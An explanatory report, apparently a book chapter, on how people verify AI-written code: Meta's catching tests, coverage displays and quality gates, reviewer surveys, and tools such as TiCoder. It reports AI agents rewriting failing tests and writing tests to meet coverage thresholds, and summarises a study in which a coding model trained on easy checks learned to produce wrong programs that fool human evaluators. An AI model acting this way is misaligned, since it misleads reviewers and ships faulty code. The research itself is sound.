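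A catching test, by contrast, must pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Suppose the shop's program correctly approves unsigned refunds up to and including 500 dollars, but an AI agent accidentally changes "at most 500" to "below 500" while tidying the code. A test that expects "approve" for exactly 500 dollars then passes on the old version and fails on the new one. TestGen-LLM would discard that test if the tool were run on the new version, whereas a catching tool looks for such tests.

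Meta (2026) cites the growth of AI-written code as a reason for the approach. Changes now arrive faster, and a test generated for one change needs no upkeep afterwards. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Meta has run since September 2025. It works overnight on changes that another program has flagged as risky, and it generates tests in two ways.

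The simpler method treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old version. A language model then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one, without accounting for the change's purpose.

In the second method, the model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary. It lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong and builds a mutant of the old version for each. It then writes tests that kill these mutants and runs the tests on the actual change, where they may expose a real mistake.

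For comparison, Becker and colleagues ran Meta's earlier tools on the old versions and checked whether any of the resulting tests failed on the change.

| Method | Tests generated | Passed before the change and failed after it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, with its coverage filter | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
| TestGen-LLM, without the coverage filter | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
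| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

Removing the coverage filter doubled TestGen-LLM's share of failing tests. Together, the two new methods reached 3.8%, about four times the rate of the older tools in their usual form but less than twice the rate of TestGen-LLM without its filter.

The fourfold increase is in failing tests, each of which may indicate a bug or be a false alarm. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents it as an increase in bugs found, which the experiment did not measure.

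### Four false alarms for every confirmed bug

Nearly all the failures were false alarms. Often the programmer had intended the new behaviour. In other cases the test was flawed, for instance because it used a badly built stand-in for another part of the system or required the code to call a function a set number of times.

Meta's engineers manually reviewed 600 failures and turned the patterns they found into rules. One rule flags a failure as suspicious if the change was only supposed to reorganise the code, since reorganising code shouldn't change its behaviour. Three language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also rated how likely each failure was to be a real bug.

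These ratings cut human screening work by about 70%. The models were right more than 98% of the time when they dismissed a failure as a false alarm, but Becker and colleagues point out that a program that dismissed every failure would also score well. They believe the dismissed failures included no real bugs, but they could have confirmed this only by investigating those failures too.

They also compared changes that human reviewers had accepted with changes that were rejected, abandoned or sent back. With the simpler method, the ratings indicated a real bug significantly more often in the second group. With the method that infers a change's purpose, which produced more failures, the difference was not statistically significant.

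People then decided which failures were worth a programmer's time, and contacted 41 engineers between mid-September and the end of October 2025. Eight confirmed a problem, so about 80% of the alarms were false even after the screening. With so few cases, the share of real problems could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Meta concluded that four of the eight would have caused severe failures. Engineers added protective code in response to two others and abandoned the change in the last two cases.

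Harman and colleagues had suggested aiming for at least four real bugs per false alarm, but the result was about four false alarms per real bug. Becker and colleagues argue that a low rate of real bugs is tolerable if a false alarm takes little effort to dismiss, and engineers reported that dismissing one took only a few minutes. If so, recipients spent perhaps a quarter of an hour for each real problem found, not counting the time of the colleagues who screened the failures first.

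The alarms took engineers little time to handle, largely because of how Meta worded them. Meta told the engineer how the program's behaviour had changed, without including any test code, and asked whether the engineer had expected the change. Only engineers who were surprised had to look at the test. For the shop, the message would be: "The program used to approve an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars and now refuses it. Is that what you wanted?"

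A shop manager could answer that question without reading any code. But Meta has tried the approach only with engineers, most of whom had just written the change and remembered its purpose. Some questions were much harder even for them and would mean little to a shop manager, such as whether the order of a few items in a large data structure should have changed.

The method also depends on the old version being right. If the refund program contained the bug from the start, no earlier version approves 500 dollars, so a test that expects "approve" fails both before and after any unrelated change, and Meta's system ignores it. A program that an AI system has just written from scratch has no earlier version to compare against.

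Harman and colleagues want catching tests to cover new functions as well. In their example, a programmer adds a function that calculates the distance to a supplier and forgets to make the result positive. A test that rejects negative distances would catch the mistake without comparing the code to an earlier version, because everyone knows that distances are not negative. A model could not work out the shop's refund limit from common knowledge in this way.

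A programmer who receives no message from the system also cannot tell how much less likely the change is to contain a bug. The method that infers a change's purpose produced a failing test for 49 of the 617 changes it examined, and Becker and colleagues do not estimate how many of the other 568 contained bugs.

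## What reviewers of AI-written pull requests are shown and what they accept

Meta's catching tool shows an engineer a question about what the program does. Most pull request reviewers see only the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes) and the results of some automatic checks. These include a green tick if the tests passed, often a coverage percentage, and sometimes the result of a quality gate. A company that runs thousands of tests on every change has to condense the results, and each of these displays leaves out something different.

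The tick on a pull request leaves out the most information. It shows that every test that ran has passed, but not how many ran, whether any of them runs the new lines, or whether the agent rewrote a test that its code had failed. The diff would contain the rewritten test, but a reviewer is likely to notice the change only if they read the changed tests as closely as the changed program.

### Forty new lines in a large code base

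Suppose the shop's software has grown to 100,000 lines, and its tests run 80,000 of them. An AI agent submits a pull request that adds 40 lines for handling refunds. Total coverage, the share of all lines that the tests run, stays at about 80% whether or not the tests run any of the new lines.

| New lines that the tests run | Total coverage | Coverage of the changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 80.0% | 0% |
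| 32 of 40 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 40 of 40 | 80.0% | 100% |

Before rounding, the total ranges only from 79.97% to 80.01%. In a 400-line program with the same 80% coverage, adding 40 untested lines would lower the total to 72.7%. Reviewers can therefore use total coverage to notice a single poorly tested change in a small project, but not in a large one.

Coverage of the changed lines solves that problem but doesn't show whether old code has lost coverage. If the agent also deleted the only tests that ran 1,000 lines of old code, total coverage would fall to 79.0%, while the changed lines could still show 100%. The measure also leaves out old code that behaves differently because of the change. If one of the 40 lines raises a limit that the shop's fraud checks also use, the fraud checks change too, but none of their lines count as changed.

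Reviewers can't tell from either percentage which lines the tests missed. The eight missed lines in the middle row might print a message, or they might restore a customer's order after the connection to the bank has failed. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, AI-written tests checked that kind of error handling worst.

### Colours and comments in the diff

Many tools colour the lines of the diff, for instance green for those the tests ran and red for the rest, so the reviewer can see the eight lines and judge whether they matter. Google also shows coverage during review. Marko Ivanković, Goran Petrović and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company calculated coverage for a billion lines of code every day, in seven programming languages, and that showing it for each change was a key part of making it useful. They also surveyed 3,000 Google developers, of whom 512 replied. The study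 covered adoption and opinions, not whether reviewers who saw the coverage let fewer bugs through.

Green means only that a test ran the line, so the faulty comparison in the refund program is green too. Colour is also hard to interpret for reviewers who can't read code, because they can see that a line is red but not what a customer would have to do to make it run.

Google's other display, which Petrović and Ivanković described in 2018, gets closer to the bug by posting surviving mutants as comments in code review. To limit the number of comments, the system makes mutants only for lines that the change touches and the tests already run, and it skips lines that its rules class as uninteresting. On the refund program, a comment might say that no test fails when "below 500" becomes "at most 500". Of the displays so far, only this one would direct attention to a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

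But the comment doesn't show which version is right, and an agent told to resolve all comments can clear it with the test that wrongly expects "refuse". A change without comments is also ambiguous, because it may have no surviving mutants or the tool may have made no mutants where the bug is.

In 2021, Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants from Google's code reviews. Developers who kept seeing mutants wrote more tests over time, and fewer mutants survived in their later changes. The researchers also examined high-priority bugs that Google had already fixed. For about 70% of them, the tool would have reported a surviving mutant linked to the bug on the change that introduced it. This evidence is better than any for coverage colours, but Google did not randomly assign which developers saw mutants. The tool would also have prevented those bugs only if whoever read its comment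 had written a test that expected the right result, which is more reasonable to assume of Google's engineers than of an agent that takes its expected results from its own code.

### A quality gate for AI code

A quality gate reduces several measurements to a pass or a fail. Sonar, which makes the code analysis tool SonarQube, sells one specifically for AI-written code. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, the documentation for version 2026.5, lists six conditions, all of which apply only to new code:

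- no new reliability issues
- no new security issues
- no new maintainability issues of medium severity or worse
- no new risks from outside packages that the code depends on
- at least 80% coverage
- at most 3% duplicated code

If only lines are counted, 32 tested lines out of 40 is exactly enough to pass. A reviewer who sees "passed" can't tell whether the tests ran 80% of the lines or all of them, so the eight untested lines are hidden again. The refund program with its first two tests has 100% coverage and would probably meet the other conditions too, but none of the six checks whether the program does what the shop asked for.

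A pass can also mean that the gate checked only five of its six conditions. The gate skips the check on outside packages for customers who don't have the separate subscription it requires. Sonar calls this check important because an agent may install a package that nobody has vetted.

The conditions have also changed within the year. Sonar's *Quality gates for AI code*, the documentation for version 2026.1, describes the previous gate, which had seven conditions, three of them on the whole code base. Two required a human review of "security hotspots", passages that the tool considers sensitive but leaves to a person to judge. Sonar also recommended adding a condition on total coverage, since older parts of a project might already contain AI-written code. The new gate has no conditions on old code and does not require human review. Sonar presents it as a balance between protection and speed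 of development, which is a legitimate choice, but a manager who sees only the pass or fail result would not notice the difference.

Companies can also make their own gates stricter. Sonar, which has an interest in selling gates, suggests requiring 90% coverage of new AI-written code, which would cut the untested lines allowed in the 40-line change from eight to four. The stricter gate would not necessarily catch more bugs. Among suites from the same model, coverage was only weakly related to whether a suite caught the bug, and an agent that can see the threshold can write tests until coverage reaches it.

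### A badge for the project

Sonar's *AI Code Assurance* describes an arrangement of the same name that combines a label for projects containing AI-written code, a default gate, and badges that a company can publish on its website. A project gets the assurance status when somebody has marked it as containing AI code and applied a gate that is "qualified" for the purpose.

Qualifying a gate takes one menu command, and any gate is eligible. Sonar advises companies to review its own gate's conditions before writing a different one, but does not require them to use the same conditions. A user of version 2026.1 asked on Sonar's forum what qualification involved. According to the reply in *Clarification Needed on AI Code Assurance in SonarQube*, Sonar performs no special checks on a qualified gate. It enforces the gate as usual and displays a badge to recognise that the project applies a standard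 the organisation considers appropriate.

The badge is a company's statement about its own rules, so two companies can display the same one even if one requires 90% coverage and the other requires none. It applies to the whole project and doesn't change with each pull request, so a reviewer learns nothing from it about the 40 lines under review. A customer who sees it on a website may well take "assurance" to mean that somebody has checked the software, and has no way of knowing what the gate required.

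According to the forum reply, SonarQube detected AI-written code by looking for a match between a developer's use of GitHub's assistant Copilot and the code they submitted. Sonar has marked that feature for removal. This method would miss code from any other agent, so a project without the AI label could still have contained plenty of AI-written code.

### Labels on a single change

Teams can also label each pull request with its origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing such a label where the review happens, because people are poor at recognising machine-written code unaided. Its main evidence is a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 participants inspected and repaired short pieces of code.

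*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the label "AI-generated" can be inaccurate for a whole pull request, which may combine a framework that one person wrote, a function and tests that an agent wrote, and later repairs by a second person. To judge the tests, reviewers would benefit most from knowing whether the expected results came from the same source as the code, but a label for the whole request does not show this. Reviewers may also stop noticing the label in a code base where nearly every change carries it. The guide therefore advises teams to measure whether labels change what reviewers do, rather than count the labeled changes.

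### What 239 practitioners say they accept

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked code reviewers how they treat human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited from open-source projects where agents are active, from other established projects, and through LinkedIn, and analysed answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40. Each person answered the same questions twice, once for each kind of pull request.

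| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Enough to approve: tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If a doubt remains: approve and note it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
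| If a doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If a doubt remains: block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Overall, 64.9% gave the AI-written change a lower initial rating than the human-written one. The differences in the table are statistically significant except the one on explanations.

The fall from 41.0% to 23.8% is the result most relevant to coverage. Rahman and colleagues asked about tests that cover the risky behaviour, not about a coverage percentage. Such tests are stronger evidence than a percentage because somebody has identified the risk and checked that the tests address it. If fewer than a quarter of reviewers would usually approve an AI-written change on that basis, reviewers would presumably give even less weight to a figure such as 94% coverage.

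For difficult logic, 65.0% of respondents said that they run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one. Missing or weak tests stop a review about equally often in both cases, at 46.9% and 47.7%. Respondents thus use tests more to investigate an AI-written change, but accept them less often as the reason to approve it, which is sensible when the tests' expected results may have been copied from the code. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests or overconfident descriptions.

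Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for the change. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% stop reviewing an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. About a third wanted a person to state that they could explain and maintain the code, and a similar share wanted a summary of which parts the AI had written, but no coverage display includes such a statement or summary.

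Most respondents fall back on their own reasoning about the code, which a non-expert reviewer can't do. An accountant who has to accept a program has only its tests, its label and somebody's explanation to go on, and experienced reviewers say they discount these signals. The accountant could still judge the critical cases, as the shop manager could, if the display showed them.

All these figures are self-reported, and the survey's design may have exaggerated the contrast. Each question appeared twice on the same page, first about human-written changes and then about AI-written ones, and respondents knew that the survey was meant to compare the two. They may also have had different kinds of change in mind, such as a colleague's small correction and an agent's large rewrite. Still, half of them gave the same answer for both when asked what was enough to approve a change, so not all of them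 were simply reporting the difference that the researchers seemed to expect.

### What reviewers do

The trade publication LeadDev reports on a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed large technology company. AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as other changes and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are objections that hold up a change. This is consistent with the stricter standards reported in the survey, but reviewers could instead have applied the same standards to worse code. In public repositories, however, many agent-written pull requests receive no human review, according to earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues.

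Experiments can measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The study varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label.

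Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The study could have missed a small effect of the label, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of AI-written code as strong as the survey found.

The comparison itself is probably part of the explanation, since rating both kinds of change on one page gives people a reason to tell them apart, while someone who sees one revision with one label mostly has to assess the revision. The survey also covered much more than the label, including whether the reviewer knows the author and whether anybody can answer questions. Earlier experiments with labels also had conflicting results. In one by Huang and others, described by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted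 changes slightly less often when the label named a machine, in this case an automatic repair tool from before language models. In Tang's study, telling people that a language model had written the code made them check it more in some respects and perform better. Those participants were repairing the code themselves, which gives more opportunity to check it than clicking "accept" does.

In the survey, reviewers say that they trust their own reasoning over the tests for AI-written changes. But the experiment suggests that reviewers' judgement gets worse as code gets more complex, which is also when they most need other evidence. Singh and colleagues recommend that review tools draw attention to complexity. A coverage percentage doesn't do this, since 40 complex lines and 40 simple ones can both have 100% coverage.

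### Feeling sure and agreeing

Reviewers' confidence in a display also poorly predicts how it affects their decisions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working developers. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject nine real pull requests from an open-source collection of algorithms, with a recommendation from GPT-4o. For three pull requests they saw only the recommendation, for another three they also saw the reasons for it, which averaged about 320 words, and for the remaining three they saw both, plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines of the diff.

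| Display | Stated trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With reasons and explanations in the diff | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People trusted the tool most when it gave the fullest explanations, and significantly more than when it gave none. But the full explanations did not lead them to follow its advice significantly more often than the bare recommendation did. They followed it most often when they saw the reasons alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to object to. Every comment expressing disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from the version with full explanations. This interpretation is tentative because, after correction for multiple comparisons, there was no significant difference between the two versions with reasons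 in how often people followed the advice. A programming error also distributed the pull requests unevenly among the displays, so differences between the pull requests may account for some of the results.

All nine recommendations matched the project's actual decisions. Agreeing was always correct by that standard, so the experiment couldn't show whether a display leads people to accept bad advice. This is a serious omission in a study of trust. Gao and colleagues acknowledge it and propose repeating the experiment with some faulty recommendations.

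### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown professional reviewers the same AI-written pull request with different coverage displays and measured which faulty changes they accepted. Rahman and colleagues call for a similar experiment that would compare labels alone with fuller packages of evidence, measuring the defects reviewers find, their confidence and the time they take. Google's work on mutants followed developers over time without random assignment, and studies in which programmers judge generated code through its test cases involve a different task from reviewing pull requests.

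Such an experiment would need both right and wrong changes, because a display can raise acceptance of both. Suppose, to invent some figures, that reviewers get 100 right changes and 100 wrong ones:

- With a bare tick, they accept 60 of the right changes and 40 of the wrong ones, so 40% of what they accept is wrong.
- With "94% covered" next to the tick, they accept 80 and 60. They feel surer and approve more, and 43% of what they accept is wrong.
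- With comments about surviving mutants, they accept 60 and 20, and the share of wrong changes falls to 25%.

Reviewers asked about their confidence might well rate the second display highest, although it is the one that gives false assurance. The experiment would not have to be unusually large. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong changes requires about 95 independent decisions per display. With as many participants as Singh and colleagues had, researchers could compare four displays on a single faulty change, but they would need more people to measure how those displays affect the acceptance of correct changes.

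## Programmers judging generated code by its tests

Pull request reviewers usually see test results as a tick that means all the tests passed. A tool can also show a person one test input with a proposed result, and the person decides whether the program should behave that way. Researchers have tried both uses of tests with people judging AI-written code. Almost all of these people could program, so for each finding it matters which part of the task required that skill.

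### Picking the test that separates the programs

TiCoder, a Microsoft research tool, uses tests to ask users what they want their code to do. An early paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), relied on simulated users and left a study of real users for later. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) ran that study in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*.

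With TiCoder, a programmer describes a function in words, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the programmer one test. The programmer answers that the expected result is right, that it is wrong, or that the input makes no sense, such as the square root of a negative number. TiCoder drops every candidate whose behaviour contradicts the answer and starts the next round. In a second version, the programmer types in the correct result.

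To get the most out of each answer, TiCoder picks the test that comes closest to splitting the remaining programs in half:

*score = smaller group ÷ larger group*

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and a test that all the programs pass or all fail scores 0.

In the paper's running example, a function should return true only if a text consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. The model wrote three programs. Programs A and B wrongly accept extra underscores, A also wrongly accepts capital letters, and program C is correct. The model also wrote three tests, two of which expect the wrong result.

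| Proposed test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello_world" gives true | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The first two tests tie. If TiCoder shows "aa_bb_cc" first, the programmer answers that true is wrong, and that one answer eliminates A and B, leaving only the right program. If it shows "Hello_world" first, the same answer eliminates only A. TiCoder then shows "aa_bb_cc", which scores 1 because it splits the remaining two programs evenly.

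Before it receives any answers, TiCoder ranks the programs by how many tests they pass. Program A, the worst of the three, ranks first because it passes all three tests. A reviewer who relied only on passing tests would have chosen it.

The method can find an input that coverage misses. Suppose a model writes five versions of the refund program, three with "below 500" and two with "at most 500". All five agree on 100 and on 900 dollars, so tests of those amounts score 0. If the model has also proposed a test of an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars, that test scores 2/3 and TiCoder shows it to the user. But if all five versions share the mistake of using "below 500", that test also scores 0, and TiCoder does not rank it above the others, so the scores do not help the user find the mistake.

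The formula also ignores programs that crash. In one case, 8 programs passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The test's score of 8/11 was the highest for that task. But the reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the correct answer was that the input made no sense, and TiCoder could not drop any programs.

### Fifteen programmers and three assistants

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities, most of them with more than five years of Python experience. Each did three short tasks, with a 15-minute limit and a different assistant for each task. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made, and the programmer had to say which one was correct, if any.

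The first assistant listed all five programs. The second asked the programmer to approve or reject two tests, then listed only the programs that matched the answers. The third showed only the inputs from those two tests and asked the programmer for the results. Participants could run the programs whichever assistant they had.

| | All five programs listed | Approve or reject a result | Supply the result |
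|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks correct | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-rated mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant, while the rise to 0.64 is not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

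It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the questions themselves. Correct answers cut the list to three or four programs, which by itself raises the chance that a blind guess is right from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Participants also kept the two tests and could run them on the remaining programs. The researchers had made sure that the tests would rule out one or two of the wrong programs, which a tool in daily use can't guarantee.

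### Approving a result and supplying one

In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everybody who saw the test with the result 0 approved it. Of those who had to supply the result themselves, half wrote 3, presumably because 3 is the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might also have approved a 3 if the tool had proposed it. In the underscore task, however, both proposed results were wrong, and everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected both.

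When a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder drops every right program and keeps any wrong ones that agree with the mistaken answer. If the user has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, a right program has only a 59% chance of surviving five questions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on two collections of short Python tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one of them, MBPP, the first program from GPT-4-32k passed the hidden tests 67.1% of the time. TiCoder's top choice passed 81.6% of the time after one approval or rejection and 83.7% after five, so most of the gain came from the first question. When the simulated user supplied results, the figures were 84.8% after one question and 85.8% after five. Supplying results worked slightly better in the simulation, where the user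 made no mistakes, but the real programmers did better when they only had to approve or reject a result. With only 15 programmers, that difference is uncertain, but it is consistent with the errors they made.

### Programs that suit the evaluator's tests

TiCoder chooses the test inputs, whereas the evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) chose their own, and a model could learn to do well on the kind of input they chose.

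Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues applied a version of it to a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on difficult algorithmic problems. Because they had too few human ratings of programs to train on, they first watched how people judge a program. People wrote 2.4 tests on average, all simple, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest of a problem's roughly 34 tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

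Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run tests, and earned up to 9 dollars for a correct verdict. They were not told which version of the model had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
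| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often after the training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors than before. They spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator tried. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the mistake easy for evaluators to find. The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to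 rely on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Passing a simple test is good evidence that a program is correct only while easy and hard errors tend to occur together. A program that mishandles unusual inputs often mishandles some ordinary ones too, so success on ordinary inputs is a reason to trust it on the rest. Training that rewards only success on ordinary inputs removes the errors that show up there and leaves the others. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are wrong both before and after the training, and evaluators accept all the right ones. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, they would also accept 15 wrong programs before the training and 24 after it, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 23% to 32%.

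The evaluators wrote their tests after the model was trained, so it could not have seen them, but they resembled the tests used in training. Hiding tests from an AI system therefore doesn't make them independent if their author tries the same few easy inputs as everyone else.

The evaluators did state their intention, since anyone who writes a test has to decide what the result should be. But a person can give the right expected result for 100, 200 and 900 dollars and still accept the faulty refund program, because it handles those amounts correctly. TiCoder's advantage is that it looks for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. It would be worth trying on a model trained on easy checks.

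Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded for passing all the tests. Its programs were correct more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. The harm therefore came mainly from the easy checks rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The paper's title is broader than its programming result, because the training used no human ratings and the model was small even for 2024. The comparison between evaluators is only just significant (p = 0.049). The experiment shows that training on easy checks can lead evaluators to accept more wrong programs, but it doesn't show how strong this effect is in current commercial models.

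All ten evaluators could read code, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of weaker and stronger evaluators as a limitation. When the programs were less readable, these students had only the tests to judge them by. Someone who cannot program is always in that position and would probably do no better.

### Watching the values as the code runs

Another way to make checking easier is to show what happens inside the program. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor that displays each variable's value beside the line of code that sets it and updates the display at every edit. Seventeen people, mostly students, each chose among five AI-written suggestions in two 10-minute tasks. Eight had the live display, while the other nine ran the code with a button and had to add print commands to see anything except the final output.

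The first task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and resolve ties alphabetically. In "agtcagtc", "ag", "gt" and "tc" each occur twice, so the answer is "ag". None of the five suggestions was correct. Three people without the live display did not notice that the program they submitted got ties wrong. One of them never ran the code, and the other two tried only one suggestion on the given input. One of the three had relied on a code comment that described alphabetical ordering, which the code below it did not implement. Ferdowsi and colleagues count these cases as over-reliance on the AI.

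The second task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three participants without the live display ran out of time before they had decided. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance, though it could also be described as slowness. One participant kept changing a print command and rerunning the code, and lost track of which suggestions had looked good.

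All six failures occurred in the group without the live display, but with so few people the difference is not significant in either task (p = 0.206 for each). One person failed at both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.03, but it combines two opposite kinds of error and was not part of the study's plan. The live display lowered mental load in the task with the table, but not in the one with letter pairs.

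Five of the eight people with the display found the fault with ties by seeing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. One person in the other group found it that way. This was possible only because the researchers had supplied an input containing a tie. Viewers also have to judge for themselves whether the values reveal a fault. A programmer who sees equal counts remembers the rule about ties, but a shop manager would first have to know what each variable stands for.

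Highlighting parts of the code helps less reliably. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that 30 programmers got no benefit from highlights on code to which the AI model had assigned a low probability. A model may assign a low probability to a variable name, where any choice would do, and a high probability to a wrong calculation. Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to change did speed up their work. But the researchers predicted those changes by watching other people correct the same programs, and no such corrections exist for new code.

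### Beginners who can say what they want

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, separately tested two skills that the other experiments mix. They gave 32 students in a first programming course five tasks each. In each task, the student read a description of a function and wrote down what it should return for three inputs, then read an AI-written program for the same description and predicted what that program would actually return.

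One function reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. For "cat" and "dog" it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, so it returns "dog" and "cat". A student can work out the correct output from the description with some care, but has to follow the code line by line to work out the faulty one.

The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks. The causes included unfamiliar Python syntax and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right. The programs came from Code Llama, an older model, but tracing code is probably still difficult.

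However, once the student has written "god" and "tac", a tool can do the tracing by running the program and pointing out the difference. The third TiCoder assistant in effect does this, which removes the part of the task that needs programming skill. People can still state the wrong expected result, as even experienced programmers did for the list 1, 2, 4, 6.

People seldom check this carefully unless asked to. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes an earlier study of GitHub Copilot with 24 less experienced participants, in which the experimenters saw eight cases of someone accepting code without trying to check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described a recent task they had done with AI. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher ran the code, but only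 3% mentioned automated tests. Phrases such as "I tested it" counted as running the code, so the true share for automated tests may be somewhat higher.

These researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, while experienced ones rated it below. A person's sense of having checked enough is therefore a poor substitute for a record of which questions they answered.

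### What newer models get wrong

Asking people about their intentions may have become more useful as models have improved. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 148 hard Python tasks. They judged that 82% to 83% of the bugs were visible in a plain-language description of what the code did. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified and the model made a plausible guess, for example by dropping records the user wanted to keep. Automatic checking cannot settle such cases, as with the SWE-bench patches that researchers could not classify.

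Yuan and colleagues doubt that test cases are the best way to ask programmers about generated code. Tests check only some of a program's behaviour, and in data analysis the outputs are often statistics that nobody can judge by eye. Their tool translates the program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules so that the translation doesn't hide mistakes. A language model then compares the translation with the request and marks suspicious lines, and the user confirms the problem, keeps the line or explains what they meant. For the refund program, the tool might mark "if the amount is below 500" and display a question about a refund of exactly 500.

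This tool raised the share of programs that passed the benchmark's tests from between 28.7% and 73.2% to between 65.4% and 93.5%, depending on the setting. TiCoder and two other interactive methods did significantly worse. The figure of 82% to 83% is probably optimistic for ordinary users. The two experienced programmers who judged whether each bug was visible could see the failed test and the error message, and a mistake in a description is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows what went wrong.

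### A choice between two answers

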